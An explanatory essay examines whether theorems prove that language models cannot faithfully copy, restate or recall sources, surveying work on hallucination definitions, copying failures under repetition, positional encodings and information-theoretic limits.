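# Can language models be proven incapable of reproducing sources faithfully?

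## What does fidelity to a source mean, and what would a proof of incapacity have to show?

A text is faithful to a source if it reports what the source says without adding to it or contradicting it. People now ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to quote contracts and summarise medical notes, and the results are of little use if they are unfaithful. Researchers call the models' failures to report sources faithfully "hallucination", a term that also covers several other kinds of error. Since 2024, a handful of papers have offered proofs that language models cannot avoid hallucination. Whether those proofs apply to reporting sources depends on how each one defines an error and on how the models work.

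### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describe the usual way of making them, byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text and replaces it with a new symbol. In the string "abcababc", replacing "ab" with "d" gives "dcddc", and replacing "dc" with "e" then gives "ede". After many rounds on text from the internet, most common words have their own token, while rarer words stay in pieces. The conversion is reversible, so turning a source into tokens loses no information.

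Given a prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from Krishnamurthy (2026), *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, the candidates after "The dog chased" are "cat" with probability 0.659, "ball" with 0.242 and "car" with 0.099. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the same computation on the longer text. The user can set the temperature, a number that controls how random the draw is. Halving the temperature in this example raises the probability of "cat" to about 0.86, and at a temperature close to zero the program draws the most probable token practically every time.

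How a program chooses tokens affects how reliably a language model copies a passage. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. Suppose a model gives each correct next token a probability of 0.999. If the program samples tokens according to the model's probabilities, it will reproduce a thousand-token passage without error only about 37 per cent of the time. If it always takes the most probable token, it will reproduce the passage perfectly.

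The probabilities depend on the model's weights and on the text in its context window. The weights are the numbers in which the model stores what it learned. Training adjusts them until the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a vast collection of text (about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3, according to Baptista and colleagues), and they stay fixed when training ends. The context window is the limited stretch of text that the model can read at once. Llama 2, from 2023, had a window of 4,096 tokens, or several pages; Krishnamurthy gives about 100,000 as typical now. A source can therefore influence an output through its tokens in the window or through some trace it left in the weights.

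### True to the source, true to the world

In this invented example, a tourist leaflet contains the sentence "The bridge at Ostrey opened on 4 May 1932 and cost £80,000." The cost is right, but the bridge really opened on 4 May 1933. It is also a steel bridge, which the leaflet does not mention. A model with this sentence in its prompt might produce any of the outputs below. The last column concerns factuality, which is truth about the world, regardless of what any source says.

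| What the model does | Output | Faithful to the leaflet? | True of the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies exactly | "The bridge at Ostrey opened on 4 May 1932 and cost £80,000." | Yes | No |
| Paraphrases | "Ostrey's £80,000 bridge opened on 4 May 1932." | Yes | No |
| Summarises, with an omission | "The bridge at Ostrey cost £80,000." | Yes, but incomplete | Yes |
| Summarises, with a contradiction | "The bridge at Ostrey cost £8,000." | No | No |
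| Adds a true detail | "The steel bridge at Ostrey cost £80,000." | No | Yes |
| "Corrects" the source | "The bridge at Ostrey opened on 4 May 1933 and cost £80,000." | No | Yes |

A perfect copy of a source's mistake is false, and correcting the mistake makes the output true but unfaithful. A theorem about truth therefore does not automatically apply to fidelity, or vice versa. The conflict disappears if the output attributes the claim to its source. "The leaflet dates the opening to 1932" is both faithful and true, because it is a claim about the leaflet. But models sometimes correct a source's mistakes without being asked, and *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies such corrections.

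Every summary leaves things out, and it can miss the source's main point even if each of its sentences is faithful. A blank page contradicts nothing, so requiring fidelity means little without also requiring coverage, the share of the source's important content that survives. Dropping a qualifier, however, misstates the source. If the leaflet had put the cost at "perhaps £80,000", a summary without the "perhaps" would make a claim that the leaflet does not make.

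Much of the vocabulary for these errors comes from research on automatic summaries. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the document, but allows paraphrase and anything a reader can infer. It distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines these terms slightly differently, calling output intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it cannot be verified from the source. If an article reports that US regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary in which they rejected it is intrinsically wrong. A sentence about Chinese trials of a Covid vaccine, which the article never mentions,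 is extrinsic and might well be true.

Researchers do not agree on whether adding true information that is not in the source is a fault. Maynez and colleagues noted this disagreement and were willing to accept additions that improved the summary. People also make such additions. In one of the paper's examples, a journalist's one-line summary of an article about the London mayoral election added the year, 2016, which the article did not contain.

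A definition of fidelity also has to settle how much a reader may infer. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) sorts the sentences in a summary by what the document implies. A sentence is supported if the document alone implies it, and contradicts the document if the document implies that it is false. If the document implies neither, the sentence is "out-dependent" when the document and outside knowledge together imply it, and fabricated when they do not. In the paper's example, an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus mentions that he first wore "a green jacket" in 1963. A summary says he won the Masters Tournament, and only a reader who knows golf can connect the two. Two annotators applied the scheme to 2,044 sentences from machine-written summaries and found about 8 per cent out-dependent, which is a large share to leave to annotators' general knowledge. The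 scheme also assumes that the document and outside knowledge never conflict, so it does not cover cases like the Ostrey correction.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that every definition of the term depends on three choices: a "reference world" against which to check claims, what the model can see of that world, and a rule for which source prevails when sources disagree. Suppose a prompt places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would probably mark this as an error, because the prompt is the authority, but one who works on general knowledge questions might not.

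These choices change which outputs in the bridge example count as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues propose that an output contains a hallucination when at least one of its claims is false in the reference world, and a claim of unknown status does not count. With the leaflet as reference, "steel" is probably not a hallucination under this definition, although it would count as one for Maynez and colleagues. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses the world as its reference and defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Read literally, that definition makes the exact copy of the leaflet a hallucination, but not the correction.

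### Copying, restating and recalling

"Reproducing a source" can mean three different tasks, and a limit on one need not be a limit on the others.

In copying, the source is in the context window and the output has to match it token for token. Trivial programs can produce and check such a copy. A proof that language models cannot copy would therefore have to rest on something particular to them, such as their architecture or the way they learn.

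Restating covers summary, paraphrase and translation. The source is still in the model's context window, but many outputs are acceptable, and checking one requires a judgement about meaning. A proof that models can't restate faithfully would therefore depend mostly on how it defines error. If the definition allows only one wording, "Ostrey's £80,000 bridge opened on 4 May 1932" could count as an error even though most readers would accept it.

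A model must rely on recall when someone asks for the leaflet's date without supplying the leaflet. If the text was in the training data, anything the model reproduces has to come from its weights. A bound on how much text the weights can hold would therefore matter a great deal for recall but not for copying. Copying would instead be limited by a bound on how well a model can look back over a long prompt, which would not affect recall. Systems that search for a document and paste it into the prompt replace recall with restatement.

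### How to read an impossibility theorem

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no system in a stated class can meet a stated requirement under stated assumptions. What it establishes depends on all three, and published theorems differ in the class they cover. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, cover every model that a computer can run. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove their main bounds for base models, which have been trained to predict text but have had no further training. They remark that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and having it say "I don't know" to everything else.

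A proof of incapacity must also specify what the model is required to do, and therefore what counts as an error. Xu and colleagues assume that each input has a single correct output and count any other output as hallucination. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) allows each input a set of acceptable outputs, which suits restatement better. Neither definition mentions a source. One could add a source by including a document in the input and accepting only outputs faithful to it, but one would still have to show that the cases where the theorem guarantees an error include tasks of this kind.

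It also matters how much failure a theorem proves. For example, a million models could each answer the same million yes-or-no questions, with model 1 wrong only on question 1, model 2 wrong only on question 2, and so on. Every model fails somewhere, but each answers 999,999 questions correctly, and only one model gets any given question wrong. The majority answer from any three different models would always be correct, because at most one of the three can be wrong. A theorem that every single model errs would be true here, but it would not apply to the three-model combination unless the class of models it covers includes such combinations.

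"Infinitely many inputs" sounds much worse than "some input", but it need not be. Suzuki and colleagues make the point with an example that goes roughly as follows. Number all possible prompts 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and suppose that users send prompt 1 with probability 1/2, prompt 2 with probability 1/4, prompt 3 with probability 1/8, each half as likely as the one before. A model that fails on every prompt after the twentieth fails on infinitely many prompts. The chance that a user meets one of them is 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million. (Theorems of this form also live in an idealised setting where prompts may be of any length. A model with a fixed window can tell apart only finitely many.)

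A small probability of error is not enough for every use, because it is an average over the prompts that people actually send. An attacker who wants a contract misquoted will search for a prompt that causes the error. Against such an attacker, the right standard is the worst case, meaning the least favourable input, however rare. Suzuki and colleagues themselves acknowledge that whether one can neglect very rare errors depends on the application.

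Other theorems set a minimum error rate, and these are harder to dismiss. By Kalai and colleagues' reasoning, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. We can learn something about ordinary use from such a result if its assumptions hold and people's prompts resemble the ones in the theorem.

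Finally, a theorem has to specify whether abstention, or declining to answer, counts as an error. Kalai and colleagues do not count "I don't know" as an error, so a model that always gives that answer makes no errors but is useless. Xu and colleagues accept only one output as correct, so declining is a failure unless it happens to be that output. When a model works from a source, abstaining also differs from reporting that the source omits something. The answer "the leaflet does not name the architect" is a claim about the leaflet that anyone with the leaflet can check.

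A proof that language models cannot report sources faithfully would have to cover the systems people use and measure error against the source. It would also have to show that the failures occur on real documents, either often enough to matter or in places that matter, and that a model could not avoid them by declining to answer. Does any existing theorem do this for copying, restating or recalling?

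## Can a language model copy a text exactly?

To copy a text exactly, a language model has to repeat every token of the source in its context window and then stop. If it copies a 300-letter string but continues to 400 letters, it has added to the source. The model writes one token at a time, so the accuracy of the copy depends on how the model stores the source and keeps track of its position in it.

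### Models with a fixed memory

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, keeps a separate record of every token in the context window, so its working memory grows with the text. A state-space model stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, called the state, which it updates with each new token. Processing long inputs therefore takes less computation, but the fixed size strictly limits how much text the model can copy exactly.

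A model with a state of b bits can copy at most 2ᵇ different texts, because the state can take at most 2ᵇ different values. Once the model has finished reading, its output depends only on the state and the weights, and the weights are the same for every source. If two different sources leave the model in the same state, it will produce the same output for both, and at least one of the copies will be wrong. Choosing tokens at random doesn't raise this limit.

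There are about 2⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible strings of 1,000 letters, since each letter carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. A model with a state smaller than 4,700 bits therefore can't copy them all. Even with 4,690 bits, it can copy at most about one string in 1,400. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that if a source consists of L tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of D, a model with S possible states makes an error with probability at least 1 − S/Dᴸ. The proof assumes nothing about training, computing power or the number of weights.

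But 4,700 bits is less than 600 bytes. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a state of 1,000 ordinary 32-bit numbers can store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Ordinary prose also needs fewer bits than random letters, because much of it is predictable. The theorem therefore does not rule out state-space models copying fairly long passages.

The models that Jelassi and colleagues tested did much worse than the theorem allows. They compared Pythia, a family of transformers, with Mamba, a family of state-space models trained on the same text. Each prompt contained a passage from the web twice, followed by its first word, and the model had to complete the third copy. The smallest Pythia model, with 410 million weights, copied far more reliably than the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion, although the larger Mamba models had states large enough to hold the passage. Shuffling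 the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, lowered the scores of both families, and the largest Mamba model then failed on every passage of 300 tokens. In another test, the models had to find one person's number in an invented phone book, and the smallest Pythia model beat the largest Mamba model once the book had about 70 entries.

These are old models, and Jelassi and colleagues recommended hybrids that add a transformer's attention to a state-space model. The counting argument doesn't apply to a hybrid whose attention can reach the whole source. It doesn't apply to a transformer either, because a transformer stores something for every token, and a separate theorem shows that what it stores almost always determines the prompt completely. The difficulty for a transformer is retrieving the right token at the right moment.

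### Copying by matching context

Transformers retrieve information through attention. In each layer, the model compares the current token with the earlier ones and gives each of them a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. It also holds a list of numbers for each token, called a value, and uses the weights to average these values. If one token receives practically all the weight, the average is almost the same as that token's value, so the model has in effect looked that token up.

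Jelassi and colleagues proved that a transformer with only two layers can use attention to copy very long strings. Their method takes the last few tokens of the unfinished copy, finds the same sequence in the source, and outputs the token that follows it. Suppose the source is "the red boat left the old harbour" and the copy has reached "left the". This pair occurs once in the source, and the next word is "old". Matching only "the" would not have worked, because it precedes both "red" and "old".

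The guarantee depends on how often sequences repeat. For any n, there is a two-layer transformer that matches sequences of n tokens, with a chance of error below the chance that the source contains the same n-token sequence twice. In a random string of L tokens, that chance is below L²/Dⁿ, where D is the number of possible tokens. For 1,000 random letters, the bound is about 8 per cent if the model matches five letters and about one in 200,000 if it matches eight. Each extra letter divides the bound by 26, while the size of the model grows only in proportion to n, so a small transformer can copy very long random strings.

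Trained models seem to use the same method. Jelassi and colleagues trained a transformer to copy random strings, then tested it on strings to which they had added a duplicate sequence. Its accuracy started to fall only when the duplicate reached five tokens. A simple program that copies by matching five tokens had about the same accuracy.

Repetition breaks this method because the recent tokens no longer identify a unique place in the source. If a source contains two long identical stretches with different endings, the model may copy the first stretch and then continue with the text that follows the second, skipping everything in between. A string of 300 b's is the extreme case. Continuing the copy is easy because the next letter is always b, but the last few letters are the same after 200 b's as after 300, so the model can't use them to tell when to stop. The guarantee from Jelassi and colleagues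 doesn't cover this case because it depends on the absence of repeats. It also applies only to the first L tokens of the output, so a model that never stops could still meet it.

### How rounding makes a model lose count

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, set a stricter standard. A model copies up to a chosen maximum length N, called the horizon, if one fixed set of weights lets it correctly reproduce every source of N tokens or fewer and then output an end marker. The model always takes its most probable token, and sources may contain any amount of repetition. This is a worst-case standard, so a model fails if it miscopies a single source.

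To copy 300 b's under this standard, a transformer needs information about position, which designers usually supply through a positional encoding. ALiBi, for example, lowers a token's attention score by an amount that grows with the token's distance. RoPE, which most current models use, takes the lists of numbers that attention compares and rotates each by an angle that depends on its position. Some transformers have no positional encoding (NoPE), and their only information about order comes from the restriction that each token can attend to earlier tokens but not later ones.

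All of these methods affect how much weight each token receives. But if every token in the source is a b, they all start with the same value, and their weighted average is the same whatever the weights are. Position can make a difference only through the weight on some other token, such as the marker at the start of the text. If attention spreads its weight evenly over the start marker and k b's, the marker's share is 1/(k + 1), which shrinks as the run gets longer. With exact arithmetic, this share would always determine the number of b's.

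But computers round their results. If a calculator keeps three significant figures and repeatedly adds 1, it reaches 1,000, rounds 1,001 back to 1,000 and stays there. Guo and colleagues show that the running totals inside attention can get stuck in the same way. A number format with p bits has at most 2ᵖ different values. If a program keeps adding the same positive number and rounding, the total never goes down, so it must stop changing after at most 2ᵖ additions.

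Their main lemma extends this observation from one total to a whole transformer. It covers models whose only positional signal is a bias, a number that depends on the distance between tokens and shifts the attention scores, provided the bias becomes constant beyond some distance. NoPE models qualify because they have no bias. Some versions of ALiBi also qualify because rounding eventually stops the penalty from growing.

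If all the b's after a certain point in a long run have become identical in one layer of such a model, then in the next layer a b far along the run receives contributions from the fixed text before the run and the early b's, from a long block of identical b's, and from a few nearby b's that are always at the same distances. Once the block has 2ᵖ tokens, making it longer no longer changes the totals. Each layer therefore delays the point at which the b's become identical by at most n + 2ᵖ tokens, where n is the distance at which that layer's bias becomes constant. Adding these delays over all the layers gives a saturation threshold. If two texts begin identically and both end in runs of the same token at least this long, the model computes exactly the same next-token probabilities for both.

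An impossibility theorem follows. Suppose the source is a run of b's longer than the threshold, and the model has copied all but the last one. If it correctly outputs the last b, the run in the copy gets one token longer but the probabilities stay the same, so the model outputs another b where it should have stopped, and continues until it fills its context window. Any such model, however wide its layers are, must therefore either make a mistake before the end of the copy or never stop. Guo and colleagues state the theorem for families of models with ever larger horizons. If the threshold grows more slowly than the horizon N, then for large enough N the model fails on every run between N/3 and N/2 tokens long.

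For a model without positional bias, the threshold is the number of layers times 2ᵖ, where p is the number of bits of precision. A model with two layers and 8-bit arithmetic has a threshold of 2 × 256 = 512 tokens, so it can't copy a run of 513 identical tokens and stop. This could matter in practice, for example when a data file contains a long row of zeros.

At realistic model sizes, the threshold is much higher. With 80 layers and 16-bit arithmetic, it is 80 × 65,536, or about 5.2 million tokens, some fifty times the 100,000-token window that Krishnamurthy gives as typical. If the program keeps its running totals in 32 bits, the threshold rises to more than 300 billion tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out exact copying of any text that fits in the window.

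A model can fail long before its threshold, the point where failure becomes certain. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, a running total of ones stops growing at 256, although the format has 65,536 possible values. Guo and colleagues trained a six-layer NoPE model in this format. Its threshold was 393,216 tokens, but it failed about 95 per cent of the time on runs of nearly 2,000.

Leading commercial models fail much earlier still. Guo and colleagues recorded the Chinese model Qwen3.5 writing too many letters, stopping early and returning nothing when asked to copy 300 identical letters. In one of OpenAI's tokenizers, 300 b's make only 75 tokens. The theorem can hardly explain such failures. It doesn't cover models with RoPE, and it assumes that the computer adds the terms from left to right and rounds after every addition. It is not known whether other ways of adding lead to the same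 result. The theorem does predict an endless run of b's, but in these models such a run must have some other cause.

### Copying by position

Guo and colleagues also prove that a two-layer transformer can copy every string up to the horizon, including a run of identical tokens, if position affects the values as well as the attention weights. Their design rotates each retrieved value by an angle that depends on distance. When a token attends to the start marker, the marker's value is rotated one step for each token since the marker, so the angle indicates the token's position.

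A dial with five marks returns to the top after every five steps, so it shows only the remainder when the distance is divided by 5. But several dials of different sizes can identify a position together. With dials of 5, 7, 11 and 13 marks, some positions look like this:

| Position | Remainder mod 5 | Mod 7 | Mod 11 | Mod 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| 1,001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
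| 1,005 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6,005 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 12 |

If two positions have the same readings on all four dials, the distance between them is divisible by 5, 7, 11 and 13. These are different primes, so the distance is also divisible by their product, 5,005. Two different positions below 5,005 are less than 5,005 apart, so each has its own combination of remainders. This is a case of the Chinese remainder theorem. Positions 1,000 and 6,005 are 5,005 apart, so their readings match.

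Dials with few marks need little precision. Neighbouring marks are almost 28 degrees apart on the 13-mark dial, but they would be 0.07 degrees apart on a single dial with 5,005 marks, and rounding would soon make them hard to tell apart. Adding dials also extends the range quickly, since the product of the seven primes from 2 to 17 is 510,510.

The first layer of the design sets each token's dials to its position, counted from the start marker in the source and from the marker where copying begins in the copy. When the model has written k tokens, the second layer moves each dial forward by one step and finds the token whose dials match, which is token k + 1 of the source. If the copy is complete, the match is the marker at the end of the source, and the model outputs its own end marker. The lookup does not depend on the content of the text.

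Guo and colleagues prove that, for all large enough N, the number of dials needs to grow only in proportion to log N/log log N, and the number of bits of precision only in proportion to log log N. The proof assumes that each position comes with its exact remainders, which simple counters can supply outside the rounded arithmetic.

Such a proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Guo and colleagues therefore trained models on strings of up to 2,000 letters, most of them repetitive. The models with standard encodings had six layers, while those with the new encoding had two layers, half the width, and dials of 5, 7, 11 and 13 marks. The table gives the percentage of strings of nearly 2,000 letters that each kind of model copied perfectly, averaged over three training runs. The strings in the "blocks" column were made up of blocks averaging about 100 letters,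 and each block repeated a single letter.

| Positional encoding | Random letters | Blocks | One repeated letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 75.0 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| ALiBi | 99.7 | 92.7 | 12.2 |
| RoPE | 97.2 | 80.9 | 25.7 |
| Rotated values | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The RoPE models' results for a single repeated letter varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points, but the pattern is still clear. The ALiBi models in this test computed their penalties in a way that the impossibility theorem does not cover, so their failure does not follow from it.

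The models with rotated values also copied strings longer than any in their training data. Between about 2,000 and 5,000 letters, their accuracy averaged at least 98 per cent on every type of string. At 5,008 letters, just past the product of the four primes, their accuracy on random strings dropped to 0.35 per cent. There is no reason a model that matched context would fail at exactly that length, so these models had almost certainly learned to copy by position.

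### What happens in leading models

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.6-plus in June 2026. They chose strings that contain many repeats but are not just runs of one token. Some were a's and b's in random order, with 95 per cent a's. They built others by starting with a single symbol and repeatedly joining two copies of the string with a random symbol between them, so 0 might become 010, then 0100010. These recursive strings had between 128 and 4,095 symbols.

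They also tried a more practical task. The model received between 200 and 500 measurements from a simulated physics experiment, such as the swing of a pendulum, and had to rewrite them as a list in the programming language Python. The measurements repeated in cycles of two to ten values. To earn full marks, the model had to reproduce every number in order.

All five models failed on a substantial fraction of the strings, even though the strings were far shorter than the models' context windows. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50 per cent.

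To test whether repetition was responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated a block of four to ten a's and b's to make a string of 1,000 letters, then flipped each letter with a fixed probability between 2 and 30 per cent. Flipping more letters makes the string less regular and harder to compress, yet GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus copied the irregular strings more accurately. By the counting argument, a model short of memory should copy irregular text least accurately, as Mamba did when the words were shuffled. These models instead had trouble with text that takes very little memory to store, which suggests that they were losing their place.

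This also explains why language models succeed with random text. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 strings of 30 to 3,000 letters, with 50 attempts at each length. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly but sometimes failed badly on long runs. Qwen3.5 returned an empty answer in 69 of 250 attempts at a single repeated letter and 43 of 250 at blocks, but never for random letters. In a string of 1,000 random letters, five letters in a row are usually enough to mark a unique place. With only two symbols, it takes more than 20, and in a periodic string no short sequence marks a unique place.

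Wen and colleagues think models copy by a mixture of matching context and tracking position. They found signs of both in the attention weights of a small RoPE model trained on the task. Some attention went to the markers around the source, which could help establish position, and some followed the pattern of context matching. In the last layer, attention that should have gone to a single source token also went to wrong tokens nearby, at regular intervals. This evidence comes from a toy model, so it supports the explanation for commercial models only indirectly.

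Wen and colleagues' own theorems suggest that the architecture doesn't cause models' copying failures. A one-layer transformer can't copy every string of up to five 0s and 1s with any encoding that depends only on the distance between tokens, because the distance between a token and its copy depends on the length of the source, and one layer can't adjust for it. But they prove that two layers with RoPE can copy all strings of 0s and 1s up to a length that grows almost with the square of the size of the weights. Commercial models have many more layers, so their failures probably come from what they learn in training.

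The proposed repair, 2D-RoPE, changes how the model numbers its tokens. Suppose the source is on one line and the copy on the next. With ordinary numbering, each copied token comes about ten places after the original if the source has ten tokens, and about 500 places after it if the source has 500. 2D-RoPE gives each token a row and a column, and starts a new row at every line break. The original is then in the row above its copy, in the same column or a fixed number of columns away, whatever the length of the source. One layer is enough to find it there, and one-layer models trained on strings of up to 100 symbols copied strings 1,000 times as long without error.

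Wen and colleagues also trained ordinary language models with each encoding, the largest with 1.4 billion weights, and then gave them extra training on copying strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. The results below are for the largest models on strings with unequal numbers of the two symbols. (For the recursive strings, the paper's tables give conflicting figures.)

| Encoding | 1,000 symbols | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
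|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2D-RoPE | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 61.8% |

The new encoding did not lower the model's average score on tests of common sense and general knowledge, which was 46.8 per cent against 45.9 per cent for RoPE. The same copying exercises alone did not fix the copying failures of Qwen3-8B, an existing model with ordinary RoPE. But 2D-RoPE needs a line break between the source and the copy, and without line breaks it largely reverts to ordinary RoPE. A variant that learns where to start new rows kept its advantage when another symbol replaced the line break, though only in small models.

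Both sets of tests are a limited guide to everyday use. The researchers turned off or reduced step-by-step reasoning for several of the models, and the results may not hold for newer models. The strings are also much more repetitive than most prose. A paragraph of a contract rarely contains the same 20 words twice, but a whole contract with standard clauses might, as might a log file, a table with many equal entries or a computer program.

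Long texts can be hard to copy even without repetition. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models with publicly available weights to copy long decimal numbers, such as 56745205.12641613782888039275, into Python code. With 100 numbers, about 41 per cent of the 2,200 attempts included every number exactly. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 attempts did.

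Context matching should handle random digits well, so this result seems to contradict the near-perfect copying of random letters. But 300 of these numbers come to about 8,700 characters, nearly three times the longest string Guo and colleagues used, and many of the eleven models were small or old. The best of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, copied every number in every attempt at a list of 100. Its best result was 269 numbers from a list of 300 and 271 from a list of 500. Haque and colleagues suspect a cap on output length, although they had no record of output lengths to confirm it. A cap would not explain why more than half of all attempts at 500 numbers contained none of the right numbers, unless the software had also cut the prompt short. The experiment is good evidence that these systems were unreliable, but it doesn't show that the models themselves were unable to copy.

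Such errors are easy to miss. A program missing 30 of its 300 constants may still run and produce a plausible total. Haque and colleagues therefore recommend leaving exact copying and checking to conventional software.

### Texts of unlimited length

No fixed transformer can copy texts of every length. Guo and colleagues cite proofs of this for several kinds of transformer, and their own design illustrates why. Any fixed set of dials for marking positions eventually repeats its readings, so the model can confuse two positions and go to the wrong token. Adding dials would raise the length limit but not remove it.

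This matters little in practice, because the source and the copy must both fit into the context window. A designer can therefore aim for reliable copying of texts up to half the window long and ignore longer ones. For a longer document, a program can feed the model one section at a time, or copy the words itself once the model has identified the passage.

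## Does storing, shortening or combining texts force a loss of information?

A perfect copy of a source loses no information, but most people who give a language model a source want something shorter, and many ask about texts that were only in its training data. In both cases, information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, limits how much of the source the model can reproduce. This limit makes the model unfaithful only if it has to replace the missing information with something else and can't simply leave it out.

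### Processing cannot add information

Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be in any of eight villages, four in the north of a county and four in the south. A register names the village, but a clerk who reads it writes down only "north" or "south". Someone who has only the clerk's note will name the right village at most a quarter of the time, however clever they are.

Information theorists measure such losses in bits. The entropy H of an unknown quantity measures how uncertain it is. A quantity with 2ⁿ equally likely values has an entropy of n bits, so the village has an entropy of 3 bits. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. The note halves the number of possible villages, so it provides 1 bit. By the data-processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through T, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;T), so nothing derived from the note alone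 can contain more than 1 bit of information about the village.

The word "only" matters because a reader who has also seen the register can name the village, and so might a language model whose training data included the register.

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, apply the inequality to descriptions of numerical records, such as an insurer's claims. They call a description faithful for a set of questions if it settles the answers to all of them. If a description leaves η bits of uncertainty about a question with m possible answers, any model that works from the description alone gets the answer wrong with probability at least (η − 1)/log₂(m − 1). For the clerk's note, η is 2 and m is 8, so the bound is about 36 per cent, well below the true minimum of 75 per cent.

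Vandeventer and colleagues, all affiliated with a company that has its own alternative to language models, conclude that language is the wrong basis for quantitative decisions. But they grant that a model has access to the record itself if someone puts it in the prompt. Their remaining objections are mostly about records too large for a context window and about requirements other than fidelity, such as getting the same answer every time.

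*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) uses the inequality to set a limit for any task in which a model reads a prompt X and should produce a correct output Y. The task's "reliability ceiling" is I(X;Y)/H(Y), the share of the uncertainty about Y that the prompt removes. The model receives only the prompt, so its output can't contain more information about Y than the prompt does. A larger model or more training would not raise this ceiling.

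For example, if a bridge opened in one of sixteen equally likely years, H(Y) is 4 bits. A prompt that narrows the choice to four years provides 2 bits, so the ceiling is 1/2. If the prompt instead includes a leaflet about the bridge and asks which year the leaflet gives, it leaves no uncertainty about the right output, so I(X;Y) equals H(Y) and the ceiling is 1. This is true even if the leaflet is wrong, because the task is to report what it says. If the task were to give the year the bridge really opened, an unreliable leaflet would leave some uncertainty and the ceiling would be lower.

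The ceiling can also fall below 1 when every possible output is faithful. If a source determines which of eight facts to report (3 bits), but each fact has two equally good wordings (1 more bit), the prompt provides only 3 of the 4 bits needed to predict the exact output, so the ceiling is 3/4. Majumdar avoids this by treating equivalent outputs as the same, such as two computer programs that pass the same tests. The ceiling in the eight-fact example then returns to 1.

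A ceiling of 1 does not guarantee that any model will reach it. A model that does reach it can still be inaccurate, because mutual information measures only how well someone could work out the right answer from the model's output. A model that added one year to every date would reach the ceiling and get every date wrong. The theorem shows that some tasks are impossible without more context, but it does not prevent a model from reporting a source that is in the prompt.

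### What a transformer keeps of its prompt

A model might still lose part of the source as it reads. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates the list in every layer. The final state of the last token determines the probabilities for the next token. If two different prompts led to the same final state, the model would have lost whatever distinguished them, at least for choosing the next token.

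Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under certain conditions, every possible prompt gives a transformer a different last-token state with probability 1. Each token must attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the model's components must all be real-analytic, a type of smooth function. The vocabulary and context window must be finite. Training must start from random weights, drawn from a continuous distribution such as the normal distribution, and consist of a finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

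The proof takes two different prompts and treats the distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by finding one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different final states. In their example, the last token attends almost entirely to the first place where the prompts differ. The weights that give both prompts the same final state therefore form a set with no volume, and random starting weights have zero probability of falling in it. The same is true for all pairs of prompts together, because there are only finitely many. A training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten a region with volume into one without, so the probability is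 still zero after training.

This argument assumes exact arithmetic. Real computers round numbers, so different prompts can produce the same last state, as with the long runs of b's that Guo and colleagues studied. Counting also shows that some prompts must share a last state. If that state consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, it has 65,536 bits. Naming one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so naming 4,000 tokens takes about 68,000 bits, and there are more possible prompts of that length than possible states. But a transformer can also look back at the states of earlier tokens, so the source isn't necessarily lost when two prompts share a last state.

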